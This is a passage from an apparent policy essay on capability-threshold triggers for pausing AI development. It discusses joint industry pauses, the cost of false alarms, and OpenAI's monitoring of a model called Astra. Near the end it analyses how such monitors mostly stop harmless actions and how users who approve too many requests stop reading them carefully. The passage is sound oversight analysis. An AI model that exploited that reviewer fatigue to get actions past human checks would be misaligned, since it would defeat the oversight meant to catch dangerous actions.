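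Joint triggers could deal with the competitive problem, because each company would pause only if the others did. The companies would need a shared measure and an outsider to check that everyone had stopped. In the July letter, the employees acknowledge that these tools don't exist yet and that countries are under the same pressure as companies. Schulman would like companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved. That might be faster than legislation, but companies could leave a voluntary agreement as easily as Anthropic dropped its pledge.

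### Triggers and tripwires

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. In the same review, they warn against letting indicators trigger responses automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They add that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

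The two pieces of advice are compatible if people must reconsider their plans when a threshold is crossed but remain free to decide what to do. But a duty to reconsider does little to prevent the hesitation in the smoke-filled room, because officials would still have to make a visible decision on disputed evidence, and the easiest decision would be to wait for more.

The history is also weaker evidence against automatic responses than it seems. Nobody had tied a response to the professional exams or the old tests, so we can't tell from the lack of reaction whether triggers would have worked.

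How automatic a response should be can depend on how burdensome it is. Testing more often, tightening security and calling a meeting are light enough burdens to follow automatically. A halt to training or a new restriction on sales should need a decision, because a faulty measurement could otherwise cause serious harm. To prevent endless delay, the rule could set a default, so that doing nothing is no longer the easiest way to avoid blame. If the minister in the example made no decision within 14 days, the testing law would come into force for 90 days and then lapse unless renewed.

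### False alarms and trust

A wide safety margin makes false alarms more likely, and people may stop responding after too many of them. Grace collects social media posts, mostly from August 2021, in which people describe ignoring fire alarms in an airport, a hospital and blocks of flats. She also recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she was fairly unconcerned by the last alarm. These anecdotes can't show how common this is, because people who walked outside had less reason to post about it.

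The effect of false alarms on later responses could still change which trigger is best. Suppose a sensitive trigger catches 90% of real dangers but gives five false alarms first, while a strict one catches 70% and gives one. If each false alarm makes people 10% less likely to respond to the next alarm, 59% still respond after five false alarms and 90% after one. The sensitive trigger then leads to a response to about 53% of real dangers, and the strict trigger to 63%. With these invented figures, the strict trigger is better if each false alarm reduces the response by more than about 6%. Nobody has measured that loss for warnings about AI.

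A warning of transformative AI can also look false for years before it turns out to be right, so anyone who issues one should give a probability and a date by which to judge it. OpenAI worded its August announcement carefully. It said that it could not rule out Critical ability, which would still have been an honest description of the evidence if later tests had put Astra below that level.

Minor automatic responses can also reduce trust. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra will sometimes stop legitimate work, and that some users may have to review an action before the model continues. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor stops 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Only about 1% of the stopped actions would then be dangerous. A user who has approved a hundred harmless actions may not read the next request carefully, so a trained reviewer should handle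 the most serious requests.

People may also lose trust in a threshold when a model crosses it and no harm seems to follow. If Astra causes no great harm, outsiders won't know whether the safeguards worked or OpenAI overstated the danger, and they may worry less about the next model at the Critical level. OpenAI could help by publishing how many serious attacks its safeguards stopped and how many got through.
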